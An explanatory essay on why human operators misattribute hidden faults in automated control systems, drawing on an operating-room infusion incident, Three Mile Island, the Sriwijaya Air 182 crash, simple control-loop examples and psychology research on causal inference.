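# How operators of automated systems misdiagnose hidden faults

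## Operators, control loops and faults that do not show

Many automated systems measure a quantity, compare it with a target and act to close the gap, while a human operator supervises and steps in when necessary. Aircraft, power stations, chemical plants and hospital equipment all contain such systems. When a part fails and no display shows it, the operator sees only the effects and must work out their cause. The operator may blame the wrong thing, often something in plain view such as a step taken a moment earlier, and may keep blaming it even after contrary evidence appears.

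*Behind Human Error* (Woods, Johannesen and colleagues, 1994) recounts how the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant led engineers, psychologists and regulators to study such errors. The review also describes a much smaller event in an operating room, which illustrates most of the problem although it involved only a handful of parts and lasted a few minutes.

### The infusion incident

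The patient was having a coronary bypass operation. At the start of the day, the team had set up five automatic infusion devices, small microprocessor-based machines that control how fast a drug flows from a hanging bag into the bloodstream. As the surgeons opened the breastbone, the patient's systolic blood pressure (the higher of the two figures) was above 160. To lower it, a physician started one of the devices to deliver sodium nitroprusside, a potent drug, at ten drops a minute.

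The device sounded an alarm. The physician checked the tubing to the patient, found a stopcock (a small valve) closed, opened it and restarted the device. The alarm soon sounded again with the same message, which appeared to mean that no drug had flowed. By then the patient's blood pressure was falling. The physician concluded that the patient did not need the drug and pressed the button marked "off".

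The pressure kept falling, to below 60. While looking for a cause, the team checked the nitroprusside device and saw that it was off. They gave the patient extra fluid, which did not help, and then repeated injections of neosynephrine and epinephrine, two drugs that raise blood pressure, which helped. They also quickly moved the patient onto the heart-lung machine. They found only later that the nitroprusside bag, which had held 250 millilitres before the operation, was empty. The patient suffered no lasting harm.

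According to Woods and colleagues, the team had assembled the device in a way that left an open path from the bag to the patient, and at first only the closed stopcock held the drug back. Nothing was flowing, so the first alarm was accurate. Opening the stopcock was the obvious response, and it released the drug in a continuous stream. But the device measured flow by counting drops in a small chamber on the line, and a continuous stream does not form drops, so the count stayed at zero. The second alarm therefore gave the same message as the first, although far too much drug was now flowing. Pressing "off" cut the power to the device but left the path open.

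### The parts of a control loop

Engineers call this arrangement a control loop. *Control Loop*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists the usual parts, and the infusion device had all of them. A sensor measures a quantity and reports it; here it was the drop counter. A controller compares the measurement with a target, or set point, which the physician had entered as ten drops a minute. An actuator, such as a valve or a motor, carries out the controller's commands on the physical process; here it was the mechanism that adjusted the flow through the tubing. The changed flow produces a new drop count, which goes back to the controller, and the cycle repeats.

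What drives the correction is a subtraction:

error = target rate − measured rate

With the stopcock closed, the target was 10 drops a minute and the count was 0, so the error was 10. With the stopcock open and the drug pouring through, the target and count were unchanged, so the error was the same whether the line was blocked or wide open. The drop counter still counted drops correctly, but the count no longer measured flow.

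A control loop of this sort still needs an operator, a person who supervises the automated system and can intervene in it. The engineer Thomas Sheridan, in *Automation*, divides the supervisor's work into planning the automatic operation, programming the computer, monitoring, diagnosing problems when they occur, intervening if necessary, and learning from experience. For most of an operation, the anesthesiologist just chooses the infusion device's rate and monitors it. The need for diagnosis arises rarely and without warning, and it tends to arise when the patient also needs treatment.

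The device gave its operators little information for diagnosing faults. It had three buttons, each with several functions, and a small panel that displayed the target rate and messages. Alarms were very common, and one underlying problem could produce several different messages, depending on internal modes that the panel did not show. Woods and colleagues found that when alarms came one after another, physicians had great difficulty determining whether the patient had received any drug between them.

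It was hard for the team to check the fluid by eye instead of relying on the electronics. The sensor covered the drip chamber, and an aluminium shield around the bag hid the falling level inside. With several devices side by side, it was also hard to trace which tube ran where.

### Hidden faults and their symptoms

A hidden fault is a failure of a sensor, actuator or other component that no display reports directly. *System Safety Assessments* (2024), a US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) rule on the design of large airplanes, uses a similar term, "latent failures", for those "not detected or annunciated when they occur". The FAA is particularly concerned about a latent failure combining with another failure, because a fault that does no harm by itself can go undiscovered until something else goes wrong. In the operating room, the second event was a physician correctly opening a valve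 rather than another failure.

A hidden fault is noticed through its symptoms, the observable changes it causes, and these can appear far from the fault itself. Here the fault was in how the device and its tubing fitted together, while the symptom was a number on a blood pressure monitor. Many other things can lower a patient's blood pressure during heart surgery, so the number alone was not enough to identify the cause.

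Something can also mask a fault, meaning that it conceals the symptoms for a time. The closed stopcock masked the open path until the physician turned it, and then the misleading alarm masked the path. Controllers can also mask faults by compensating for them.

Woods and colleagues describe a series of incidents with the same type of device, which suggests that the problem went beyond one careless setup. In every incident, the device delivered a drug when it was supposed to be off or halted, with little or no sign that it was doing so. Setup involved about a dozen steps, and observers saw physicians frequently omit one of them, closing a small wheel on a clip around the tubing. The step had no visible connection with what the device did, and the instruction for it took up one page of a 40-page manual. Omitting it produced no warning, and to check it afterwards a physician would have had to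 disconnect the whole assembly. Physicians still easily forgot the step even after an incident in which its omission had played a part. Users knew that setup could go wrong and tried various ways to protect themselves, mostly without success.

### What the clinicians believed

An operator always has some explanation of what the system is doing and why. Forming this explanation is usually called situation assessment. A 1994 simulator study published by the NRC, the US nuclear power regulator, defines it as constructing an explanation for a plant's observed behaviour. The study uses "diagnosis" more narrowly, typically to mean searching for the causes of something abnormal. Situation assessment also goes on in normal conditions, so an operator who meets a fault already has an explanation of the system, and the new symptom must either fit it or contradict it.

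The clinicians apparently reasoned that the device was off, so it was not delivering any drug and could not be causing the low blood pressure. Everything they could see was consistent with this. Before they switched the device off, its alarms had indicated that no drug was flowing, and afterwards its display was consistent with a machine that had stopped. But on this device, "off" meant only that the power was off, which did not guarantee that fluid had stopped flowing. With the blood pressure below 60, the team had more urgent things to attend to. Woods and colleagues think they might have questioned what "off" meant in a calmer situation.

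The team chose drugs that were ideal for counteracting a large dose of nitroprusside, although nobody in the room knew that the patient was receiving one. Woods and colleagues call this a shift from diagnosis to disturbance management, because the team stopped looking for the cause of the low blood pressure and treated the pressure itself. They contrast it with a simulator study by Schwid and O'Donnell, in which about a third of the physicians undertreated a serious fall in blood pressure while they concentrated on finding its source. A missing diagnosis therefore need not be disastrous if the symptom can be treated on its own and somebody treats it.

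The treatment also led to the answer by accident. The team decided to infuse a drug to counter the fall in pressure, and nobody paid attention to the bags already on the support until someone went to hang the new one there.

### Three separate failures

In a case like this one, an operator can make at least three different mistakes, and can make any one of them without the others. People who describe such a case afterwards tend to say only that the operators "got it wrong".

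One is to choose a wrong explanation at the start. Misattribution means assigning a symptom, or its disappearance, to the wrong cause. It may be reasonable at the time, because evidence about a developing fault arrives in pieces and an operator who waited for all of it would act too late. Operators therefore have to use provisional explanations, some of which will turn out false. The infusion team is an imperfect example, since they ruled out the right cause of the severe fall in pressure but never settled on a wrong one. They came closest to misattribution earlier, when the physician took the first drop in pressure as a sign that the patient could do without the drug, which was in fact already acting.

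Operators in these situations are likely to suspect their own recent actions. They know what they did and when, and very often they did it to change the same quantities that are now moving. The suspicion is probably correct most of the time, which makes it hard to give up. Crews in the NRC study had to decide whether conditions in the reactor's cooling circuit came from their deliberate cooldown of the plant or from a fault. A valve was leaking, but two of the crews at first attributed the symptoms to the cooldown.

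The same habit might have helped in the operating room. The physician opened the stopcock, which let the drug through, and the blood pressure soon began to fall. But the second alarm appeared to rule out the stopcock as the cause. From then on, the action that stood out was pressing "off", which could only seem to make the device safer.

A different mistake is to be falsely reassured by a later event. Besnard, Greathead and Baxter (2004), using a commercial air crash as an example, describe how two events can occur in the order an operator expects for reasons unrelated to the operator's theory. The operator concludes that one event caused the other, and a wrong picture of the system seems confirmed. When the later event is an improvement that merely coincides with the operator's action, this is called false confirmation.

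Nothing of the kind seems to have misled the infusion team, but it could have. The bag was going to run out whatever they did. If they had tried an irrelevant remedy just as the last of the drug went in, the pressure might have recovered soon afterwards, and the remedy would have seemed to work.

The remaining failure is fixation, which means holding on to a mistaken situation assessment or a course of action despite opportunities to revise it. Woods and colleagues stress that the first assessment in such cases tends to be appropriate, because it fits the partial information available early on. Operators go wrong when they fail to revise it as the evidence changes. Fixation can take several outward forms, from repeating the same action to trying everything except the right one.

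Behaviour counts as fixation only if it persists over time. Cues that could have prompted a revision must also have been available, or at least potentially available, if the operator had noticed and interpreted them correctly. This second condition distinguishes fixation from ignorance, since a person who lacks the knowledge to understand a cue, or who never had access to one, is not fixated.

It is unclear whether the infusion team was fixated by that standard. They believed the device was harmless until the bag was empty or nearly empty. But the shield, the sensor and the alarm messages had removed most of the cues that could have changed their minds, and they had no particular reason to inspect the bag, which was the best cue left. Woods and colleagues credit the team with avoiding fixation, because the clinicians did not become absorbed in hunting for the cause while the patient's condition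 got worse.

That verdict seems right, though it depends on a judgement about which cues should have been enough. Woods and colleagues warn that hindsight easily distorts such judgements. A reader who already knows about the open path will find it obvious that somebody should have looked at the bag. An operator also cannot treat every discrepancy as a reason to start again, because some are false alarms, and on this device alarms went off all the time.

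## How a control system hides a fault

The infusion device hid its fault because the drop counter could not register a continuous stream. A control loop can also hide a fault by working well, because correcting the error removes the symptom that would have revealed it. A water tank provides a simple example.

### A leaking tank

The tank has a floor area of 2 m², and a controller keeps the water 1.0 m deep. A pump draws out 10 litres per second (L/s), a rate that the operator sets. The controller adjusts a valve on the inlet pipe so that the same amount flows in, and the valve can pass at most 12 L/s. The depth follows a simple balance:

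A · dh/dt = inflow − outflow − leak

A is the floor area, h is the depth and dh/dt is the rate at which the depth changes. If the flows on the right cancel out, the level stays constant. An imbalance of 1 L/s adds or removes 0.001 m³ every second. With a floor area of 2 m², this changes the depth by 0.5 mm a second, or 3 cm a minute.

Suppose a seam splits and the tank begins to lose 1 L/s. The level starts to drop, the sensor detects this, and the controller opens the inlet valve further. Many controllers keep increasing the correction as long as any error remains, which engineers call integral action. The inflow therefore rises until it settles at 11 L/s, enough to match the normal outflow of 10 L/s plus the leak, with the level back at 1.0 m. If the controller is quick, the level dips by only a few millimetres. The display then shows the same level as before the split, although the tank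 is losing 3,600 litres an hour.

The leak still shows in the inflow, which is 11 L/s when it should be 10. But to recognize this, an operator has to work out what the inflow should be at the current outflow, and most of the time the operator will be watching the level, since that is what the system is meant to control. Engineers can automate the comparison by calculating a residual, the difference between the actual reading and the one that a model of the healthy system predicts.

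The leak has also reduced the tank's spare capacity from 2 L/s to 1 L/s. A 3 L/s leak would have exceeded the original spare capacity, and the level would have started falling at once, without anyone touching anything. The controller therefore hides only small leaks, and a leak that grows slowly stays hidden until it passes 2 L/s.

The operator then raises the outflow by 2 L/s for a routine reason. The tank now needs 13 L/s to hold its level, but the valve can supply only 12, so the level starts falling by 3 cm a minute as soon as the operator makes the change. A tank without the fault would have held its level, because 12 L/s in would have matched 12 L/s out.

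To the operator, the extra outflow seems to have been too much for the tank. The level would have held without the increase, but it would also have held without the leak, and the operator knows only about the increase. The inflow reading of 12 L/s is no longer much help, because a tank without a leak would have the same inflow at this outflow. The level is now the abnormal reading, but the operator can recognise this only by knowing that the level should stay steady when inflow and outflow are both 12 L/s.

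In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) wrote that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure by counteracting its effects, so that no trend appears until the system is beyond control. Bainbridge also pointed out that operators who take over after a long period of monitoring are out of practice. When the system responds oddly, they find it hard to tell whether it is faulty or they have misjudged their own action.

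### Compensated faults in a simulated chemical plant

The same thing happens in larger systems with many loops. *Formally expressing the semantics of observer-based fault detection software* (2013) states the general rule that feedback weakens the effect of a fault and so makes the fault harder to detect.

Researchers often test detection methods on the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant modelled on a real industrial process. *Fault Detection and Identification Using Bayesian Recurrent Neural Networks* (Sun, Paiva and colleagues, 2019) groups the simulation's 21 programmed faults by how well the control system can compensate for them. It compensates almost completely for three. Another three disturb the plant at first, but then the measurements return to normal while some of the quantities the controllers adjust stay abnormal. The control system cannot compensate for the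 other 15. The leaking tank is like the second group, because its level returns to normal while its inflow stays abnormal.

One of those three is a sudden change in the temperature of the cooling water entering a condenser. According to *Distributed dynamic modeling and monitoring for large-scale industrial processes under closed-loop control* (2018), the control loops bring the temperature in the downstream separator back to normal in about 10 hours. Sun and colleagues' data cover the 40 hours after the fault begins, and the fault persists throughout. A version of a widely used statistical method that keeps only the main patterns in the data raised an alarm in about 33% of the samples from that period, or roughly 13 hours' worth. This would fit a method that stops detecting the fault once the measurements have recovered. The neural network that Sun and colleagues proposed raised an alarm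 in every sample, so the data contained evidence of the fault for the full 40 hours.

It is less clear whether operators should hear about every compensated fault. Sun and colleagues think they should not, at least when the control system absorbs the disturbance completely, because needless alarms distract operators and erode their trust. Bainbridge, however, wanted automatic systems to monitor unusual movements in the variables and to "fail obviously". The tank example suggests that a disturbance that uses no reserve can probably go unannounced, but that operators should be told about a leak that uses half the reserve, because it changes what they can safely do next.

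### Other faults in the same tank

Now suppose the leak has been repaired, but the level sensor starts reading 0.1 m too high. The water is 1.0 m deep and the sensor reports 1.1 m, so the controller cuts the inflow. The level falls until the sensor reports 1.0 m and the water is actually 0.9 m deep. The inflow then returns to 10 L/s, and every reading on the panel is normal again.

If the sensor drifts by that amount over an hour, even the adjustment is hard to see. The controller has to shed 200 litres in total, so the inflow averages about 9.94 L/s instead of 10.

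In this case the controller both causes the deviation and hides it. If it had been off, the water would have stayed at the right depth and the display would have shown 1.1 m, which somebody might have questioned. *SoK* (2025), a review of sensor vulnerabilities, describes a more violent example, in which a stabilizer with faulty motion sensors overcompensates and shakes the object it should steady. Milder errors are common, and *Early warning signals for loss of control* (2025) lists bias, noise and delay among the usual imperfections of feedback in engineered systems.

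An operator could find the error by measuring the level independently, for example with a dipstick. Otherwise, the error may go unnoticed until somebody lowers the target to 0.1 m and the pump starts sucking in air.

A stuck valve is different again, because at first the controller has nothing to compensate for. Suppose the inlet valve jams while letting in 10 L/s. As long as the outflow is also 10 L/s, the level stays correct and the controller does not signal the valve to move. The fault can last for weeks without any effect. When the operator raises the outflow to 12 L/s, the level falls by 6 cm a minute.

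The table gives the readings for each case, assuming that a flow meter measures the inflow and leaving out the brief adjustments.

| Condition of the tank | Panel at an outflow of 10 L/s | True level | Panel after the outflow rises to 12 L/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | Level 1.0 m, inflow 10 L/s | 1.0 m | Level steady, inflow 12 L/s |
| Leak of 1 L/s | Level 1.0 m, inflow 11 L/s | 1.0 m | Level falls 3 cm a minute, inflow 12 L/s |
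| Sensor reads 0.1 m high | Level 1.0 m, inflow 10 L/s | 0.9 m | Level steady, inflow 12 L/s |
| Inlet valve stuck | Level 1.0 m, inflow 10 L/s | 1.0 m | Level falls 6 cm a minute, inflow 10 L/s |

How easily an operator can diagnose the stuck valve depends on where the panel's inflow figure comes from. A flow meter in the pipe would still read 10 L/s while the controller's command was 12, and the mismatch would point to the valve. But a designer might save the cost of a meter and display the controller's command instead. The panel would then show 12 L/s, and the operator would conclude that the valve was fully open and look for the fault elsewhere. Such a display matches the state of the plant only while the actuator responds correctly to the controller's commands.

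### Three Mile Island

The best-known accident involving such a display happened at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. Shortly after 4 a.m., pumps feeding water to the steam generators stopped, and the reactor's cooling water heated up and expanded. This raised the pressure in the pressurizer, a tank partly filled with steam that keeps the cooling circuit under enough pressure to prevent boiling. A relief valve on top of the pressurizer opened, as it should have, and the reactor shut down automatically. About 13 seconds into the event, the pressure had dropped far enough for the valve to close, but it stuck open. It stayed open for 2 hours and 22 minutes. In the first 100 minutes, more than a third of the cooling circuit's water escaped, most of it through the valve.

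The control room had a light for this valve. The plant had installed it after the valve stuck open a year earlier, according to the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, the official US inquiry. But the light showed only that the valve had been sent a signal to close. The operators took it to mean the valve had closed, which was a reasonable first explanation because a normal shutdown would have looked the same.

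The operators could have caught their mistake using another instrument, a sensor that measured the temperature of the pipe carrying away the valve's discharge. One emergency procedure gave 200°F (93°C) as the sign of an open valve. The shift supervisor, William Zewe, remembered readings of around 230°F that morning, and the recorded data reached 285°F. Zewe had two reasons to discount the high readings. The pipe was usually hot because one of the valves leaked slightly, and he could recall earlier readings of just over 200°F. The relief valve had also just opened, so the pipe would need time to cool. The second reason was sound for the first few minutes but became weaker with time, because the pipe should have cooled if the valve was closed.

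The water level in the pressurizer misled the operators more seriously. They used it to judge how much water the whole circuit held, which works as long as the only steam is in the pressurizer. With the valve open, the pressure fell until, about five and a half minutes into the accident, water began to boil elsewhere in the circuit. The steam pushed water out of the reactor and up into the pressurizer, so the level rose while the total amount of water fell. The gauge measured the pressurizer's level correctly, much as the infusion device's sensor had correctly counted drops.

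The level had started to rise even before the boiling, partly because pumps were adding water. Two minutes into the accident, the high-pressure injection system started automatically and added about 1,000 gallons a minute. The operators had learned in training never to let the pressurizer fill completely, because the pressure then becomes hard to control. When they saw the level rising shortly after the injection started, they concluded that the system was adding too much water. A few minutes after the injection started, they cut it to less than 100 gallons a minute.

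The President's Commission found that the core would have escaped damage if the operators had left the injection alone, even with the valve stuck open. The automatic system was compensating for the leak, but the operators cut back the injection because its visible effect looked like the problem.

The pressure in the circuit was falling at the same time. This was a discriminating symptom, meaning an observation much more likely under one explanation than under its rivals. A leaking circuit loses pressure, whereas an overfilled one should have high pressure. George Kunder, a technical superintendent who arrived at 4:45, later told the inquiry that he had never seen a high level with low pressure. An alarm for water in the containment building's sump also sounded after 11 minutes, and about an hour in, the main coolant pumps began to shake because they were pumping steam as well as water. But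 more than 100 alarms had gone off early on, and the printer that logged them was running more than an hour behind.

At 6:22 somebody closed the block valve, a second valve on the same line. It is unclear whether anyone had diagnosed the fault. An engineer from the reactor's manufacturer had asked during a conference call whether the block valve was shut. One operator, Edward Frederick, testified that a supervisor arriving for the next shift had suggested closing it, but also that the crew closed it because they could think of nothing else to try. The pressure then began to recover, but the operators did not restore full injection for almost another hour, which suggests that they still did not realize how much water the reactor had lost.

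The inquiry found this crew's training deficient, but the readings were probably also a large part of the cause, because a crew at another plant had made the same mistake with the same readings. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse. There too the pressurizer level rose while the pressure fell, and the operators interfered with the injection, apparently because of the level. The reactor was at only 9% power, the operators closed the block valve after about 20 minutes, and nothing serious followed. The President's Commission found that neither the manufacturer nor the regulator had passed on the lesson to other plants before the 1979 accident.

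### Sriwijaya Air 182

On 9 January 2021, a Boeing 737-500 of the Indonesian airline Sriwijaya Air crashed into the sea minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 62 people on board. The hidden fault was a stiff mechanism, and two automatic systems compensated for it. The account below is based on the final report by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety investigators, which AeroInside's *Sriwijaya B735 at Jakarta on Jan 9th 2021* reprints at length.

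The aircraft had an autothrottle, which controls engine power by moving two thrust levers in the cockpit, one for each engine. Friction or binding somewhere in the right lever's mechanism sometimes stopped the autothrottle from moving it. Pilots had reported autothrottle problems 65 times in eight years, according to the Flight Safety Foundation's *‘Prolonged and Unresolved’ Problem*. Maintenance engineers mostly cleaned electrical connectors. They also ran the system's built-in test and signed off the defect when the test found no faults. They never examined the mechanical run between the cockpit and the electronics bay, even though two pilots had reported that the right lever was hard to move.

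During a normal climb at high power, both levers stay forward, so a lever that cannot move back causes no trouble, like the tank's stuck valve before the demand changes. On the accident flight, the crew had selected a gentler climb, which needed less power, and at about 8,000 feet the autothrottle began to pull both levers back. The right lever did not move, so the autothrottle pulled the left one further back to compensate. Forty seconds later, the left engine was turning at 81.5% of its reference speed and the right at about 92%. Aviacionline's *Pilot error the main cause of the Sriwijaya Air crash* reports that the left engine was down to 34% by the end of the recording.

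Together, the two engines still delivered the thrust the autothrottle required. The aircraft flew at about 238 knots and climbed at about 2,000 feet a minute, very probably close to what the pilots had selected. A pilot who checked only the speed and climb rate would have found nothing wrong.

The stronger right engine was also pushing the aircraft into a left turn while the autopilot was trying to turn right around bad weather. The autopilot countered by turning the control wheel to the right. One minute after the levers began to separate, the wheel was about 19° to the right and the aircraft was still banking 15° to the right. Nineteen seconds later, the wheel was in almost the same position, but the aircraft was banking 24° to the left. The autopilot had apparently reached the limit of the correction it could apply, as the tank's controller does at 12 L/s.

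A monitor in the autothrottle computer should have disconnected the autothrottle before then. It was designed to do so when the engines' thrust differed too much, but only if panels on the wing called spoilers had risen by at least 2.5°. The flight recorder did not store the spoilers' position, but Boeing calculated from the recorded position of the control wheel that they had reached 3.7° about a minute after the levers began to separate. The autothrottle disconnected 30 seconds after that. FlightGlobal reports that the investigators believe an erroneous spoiler signal delayed the monitor. They could not establish why the signal was wrong, but one possibility was a badly adjusted sensor, which would have been a second hidden fault.

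The crew had information about the problem. The autothrottle physically moves the levers, so the gap between them was visible. The engine instruments showed different values for the two engines, and the attitude display showed the bank to the right shrinking and then reversing, although cloud may have hidden the horizon outside. The autopilot was also holding the wheel to the right, when the wheel normally returns to the centre once a turn is under way. But a pilot might expect the wheel to be turned to the right during a right turn, and KNKT suggests that its position may have reassured the pilots when it should have alerted them.

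An excessive-bank warning sounded when the aircraft had rolled 37° to the left. Two seconds later the pilot flying disconnected the autopilot, which removed the correction that had been holding back the roll, and then turned the wheel to the left for four seconds. According to KNKT, the pilot turned it left because they had felt the wheel deflected to the right and, without checking the attitude display, assumed that the aircraft was banking too far right.

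That explanation is a reconstruction, as are the "complacency" and "confirmation bias" that KNKT thinks may have reduced the crew's monitoring, and no pilot survived to confirm any of it. The investigators could not determine what the crew was doing during 17 seconds between callouts, when the aircraft rolled from a right turn into a left one. They have firmer evidence that the gap between the levers is easy to miss. Flight data showed seven earlier splits, and none of the pilots they interviewed had noticed one until something else drew their attention. Pilots who flew the scenario in simulators also missed the gap until they scanned the engine instruments.

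In the Jakarta simulations, pilots had time to recognise that the aircraft was leaving its intended path. KNKT takes this as a sign that the accident crew could have recognised it too. The result is fair evidence that the cues were sufficient, though pilots in an investigator's simulator presumably expect something to go wrong.

A similar accident had happened in 1995, when an Airbus A310 of the Romanian airline Tarom crashed after take-off from Bucharest, killing all 60 people on board. The aviation journalist David Learmount reported that, according to the interim investigation, a thrust lever had apparently jammed at full power with the autothrottle engaged. The difference in thrust between the engines built up over more than 40 seconds, and the pilots did nothing about it until just before impact.

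## Why the visible action gets the blame

At Three Mile Island, the operators blamed the rising water level on the injection system, which they knew had just started, rather than on the relief valve, which they believed was shut. Once people know that one possible cause of a symptom is present, they have less reason to suspect another. Statisticians call this explaining away. The reasoning is sound, and the effect can be strong.

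### A known cause and an unseen one

Suppose a hidden fault is present on 1% of the occasions when a symptom might appear. The fault produces the symptom with probability 0.9, and a particular operator action produces it with probability 0.8. If neither is present, the symptom still appears with probability 0.01.

Assume also that the causes act independently, so that the symptom stays away only if every cause that is present fails to produce it. Hagmayer and Waldmann (2007), in *Inferences about unobserved causes in human contingency learning*, call this the noisy-or assumption. With both the fault and the action present, the probability of the symptom is:

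1 − (1 − 0.9) × (1 − 0.8) × (1 − 0.01) = 0.980

The same method gives 0.901 for the fault without the action and 0.802 for the action without the fault. The table applies these figures to 10,000 occasions, 100 of which have the fault.

| | Symptom appears, fault present | Symptom appears, no fault | Probability of the fault, given the symptom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator took no action | 90 | 99 | 48% |
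| Operator took the action | 98 | 7,940 | 1.2% |

An operator who sees the symptom without having done anything should put the probability of a fault at about 50%. If the operator has just taken the action, the probability is 1.2%, barely above the 1% it was before the symptom appeared.

The reason is easier to see in terms of odds. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, can be written as:

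new odds of a fault = old odds × (probability of the symptom with the fault ÷ probability of the symptom without it)

The old odds are 1 to 99. If the operator took no action, the ratio in brackets is 0.901 ÷ 0.01, or about 90. If the operator did act, it is 0.980 ÷ 0.802, or about 1.2. The fault reliably produces the symptom either way, but after the action the symptom would probably have appeared even without the fault, so seeing it barely changes the odds of a fault.

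An operator who attributes the symptom to the action and assumes that nothing is broken will be right on 7,940 of 8,038 occasions. On the other 98, the operator reasons the same way from the same evidence and misses a fault. The first attribution can therefore be rational even when it is wrong, though accident investigators mostly see the cases where it was wrong.

If a symptom appears that is 50 times more likely with the fault than without it, the odds of a fault rise from about 0.012 to about 0.62, a probability of 38%. The operator's action is still more likely to be the complete explanation, so an operator can keep believing it without making an arithmetic error. But a 38% chance of a fault justifies a check in most systems, especially if the check takes a few seconds. A second, independent symptom of the same strength would raise the probability to 97%.

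These results depend on the operator's numbers being roughly right. The most important is the 0.8, the chance that the action alone produces the symptom. If the true figure is 0.05, the probability of a fault after the first symptom is 13%, about ten times what the operator thinks. The operator of the leaking tank makes this kind of error by assuming that the extra outflow alone could make the level fall. The out-of-practice operators Bainbridge describes are likely to estimate this probability poorly.

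The assumption that the fault and the action are independent can also fail, because operators often act when something already looks odd. The physician in the infusion incident opened the stopcock in response to an alarm. An action prompted by an early sign of a fault is weak evidence of a fault, so the starting probability should be higher than 1%. If it were 10%, the probability of the fault would be 12% after the first symptom.

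### Timing

Operators know when they acted but seldom know when a hidden fault began. In *The Advantage of Timely Intervention*, Lagnado and Sloman (2004) ran four experiments on how people learn the structure of a causal chain. Some participants only watched events, while others could intervene and see what followed. Those who could intervene picked the correct causal model more often, and the second and third experiments showed that better information did not explain their advantage. The fourth supported a simpler explanation, that people who intervene treat their own action as the most likely cause of whatever changes next.

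When a symptom appears right after an action, it is usually reasonable to assume that the action caused it. If an operator makes one adjustment a day and an unrelated fault shows its first symptom at a random moment, the chance that the symptom appears in the minute after the adjustment is 1 in 1,440. Close timing is therefore evidence that the action was the cause. It is much weaker evidence when the operator makes an adjustment every few minutes, because almost any symptom will then appear soon after one. Close timing is also misleading when the action exposes a fault that was already there, as in the leaking tank.

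People can also give timing too much weight. *The order of things* (2014) cites later work by Lagnado and Sloman in which people drew causal conclusions from the order of events even when it contradicted the statistics and the results of interventions. In one experiment, participants had to work out how a virus spread through a small computer network. When the infections appeared in a misleading order, participants inferred connections that did not exist. *Time in Causal Structure Learning*, by Bramley, Gerstenberg and colleagues, also reports that timing tends to dominate people's judgements when it conflicts with statistical evidence.

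Delay makes real causes hard to recognise. In laboratory tasks where people pressed a key and judged whether it lit up a shape on a screen, they stopped detecting even a strong connection once the delay exceeded about two seconds. Operators of slow processes presumably do better, because they know that effects can take minutes or hours. Still, they can connect today's symptom with an adjustment made a minute ago more easily than with the start of a leak last week.

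An operator may also misremember the order of events. In *Time Reordered*, Bechlivanidis and Lagnado showed people a short animation in which one of three objects began to move before the object that seemed to push it. Viewers reported the events in the order that made causal sense. When later asked to recognise the clip, they preferred a version in which the events really had happened in that order. The events in such clips are very close together, so the result may not carry over to a control room, where minutes can separate an action from a symptom. Still, it suggests checking a recorded trend before accepting that the trouble began after the action.

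### Guessing at causes nobody can see

People think about causes they cannot observe, so a complete failure to consider them cannot explain misattribution. Luhmann and Ahn (2003), in *Evaluating the Causal Role of Unobserved Variables*, showed 20 people records of tests on electrical systems in which buttons might turn on a light. The records gave the state of only one button, with a note that the data on the others had been lost. Participants could decline to judge a button. With one hidden button, all of them gave a rating, although the data could not settle the answer. Participants declined in 45% of the responses about hidden buttons when there were two, and in 65% when there were three.

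In a second experiment, 24 people saw systems with one visible and one hidden button. Some systems had what Luhmann and Ahn call unexplained effects, meaning the light sometimes came on when nobody had pressed the visible button. Participants rated the hidden button as much stronger in these systems than in the others, and they were as confident about it as about the visible button.

Operators of a faulty system may see few effects that seem unexplained. A stuck valve causes no symptom until somebody changes the demand, so every symptom follows an action that can be blamed for it. The crews in the NRC study who blamed their own cooldown for the effects of a leaking valve were in a similar position, because they were cooling the plant the whole time.

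The timing of unexplained effects also matters. In *Dynamic Interpretations of Covariation Data*, Ahn, Marsh and Luhmann describe an experiment in which 50 people saw the same observations in one of two orders. Participants rated the hidden cause at 74 out of 100 on average when the unexplained effects came early, and at 62 when they came late. The researchers think that people who already suspected a hidden cause saw it at work in the later observations, whereas people who came to suspect it late did not reinterpret the earlier ones.

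Hagmayer and Waldmann directly measured how far people discount a hidden cause when a visible one is present, using a game with 60 students. Each student played the captain of a pirate ship attacking a fortress. A second, friendly ship, which the captain could not see, was also firing at the fortress. The captain had 60 chances to fire but only enough ammunition for 30 salvos. After each chance, one group of students learned whether there had been an explosion in the fortress and guessed whether the other ship had fired. Nobody told them whether their guesses were right.

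When the fortress exploded although the captain had held fire, the students guessed 98% to 99% of the time that the other ship had fired. When it exploded after the captain's shot, they guessed this only about 40% of the time. This adjustment, called explaining away, was in the right direction, because the captain's shot was already a possible cause of the explosion.

The size of the drop was not always correct. The students attacked three fortresses with different hit rates. At the third, explosions followed 67% of the occasions when the captain held fire. Only the other ship could have caused these explosions, so it must have been firing at least 67% of the time. The captain could not see the other ship to time salvos around it, so it should have been firing just as often when the captain fired. Explosions followed 90% of the captain's shots. When one did, the probability that the other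 ship had also fired was at least 0.67 ÷ 0.90, or 74%, but the students' guesses averaged 41%.

At the second fortress, the other ship needed to fire only a third of the time to account for the explosions. The same calculation gives a minimum of 41% there, and the students' guesses averaged 42%. They gave nearly the same answer at both fortresses, although the hidden cause was much more active at one of them. Hagmayer and Waldmann suggest that people are reluctant to accept two causes when one is enough.

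Yet the same students did better when asked a general question. At the end of each round, they estimated how often the other ship had fired when they had fired and how often it had fired when they had not. On average, the two estimates hardly differed. The students seem to have understood that the other ship's behaviour did not depend on theirs, but to have neglected this when explaining a particular explosion, and operators mostly have to explain particular events.

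The experiment is only indirect evidence about rare faults. If a fault has a probability of 1%, an operator can't underrate it by much, and one who dismisses it is usually right. The finding is more relevant to equipment with a recurring fault, such as the Sriwijaya aircraft, which had 65 reports of autothrottle trouble. In such equipment the hidden cause is often present, and people may underrate it whenever they have something visible to blame.

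However, people evidently have no general aversion to hidden causes. In *Unifying inference and selection in singular causal explanation*, Droop, Quillien and Bramley gave 284 people short stories about, for example, a contestant in a cookery show. Participants learned which dishes the contestant had finished but not which had impressed the judges, and then chose one event as the explanation of the result. They chose an unobserved event 61% of the time, more than the researchers' model predicted.

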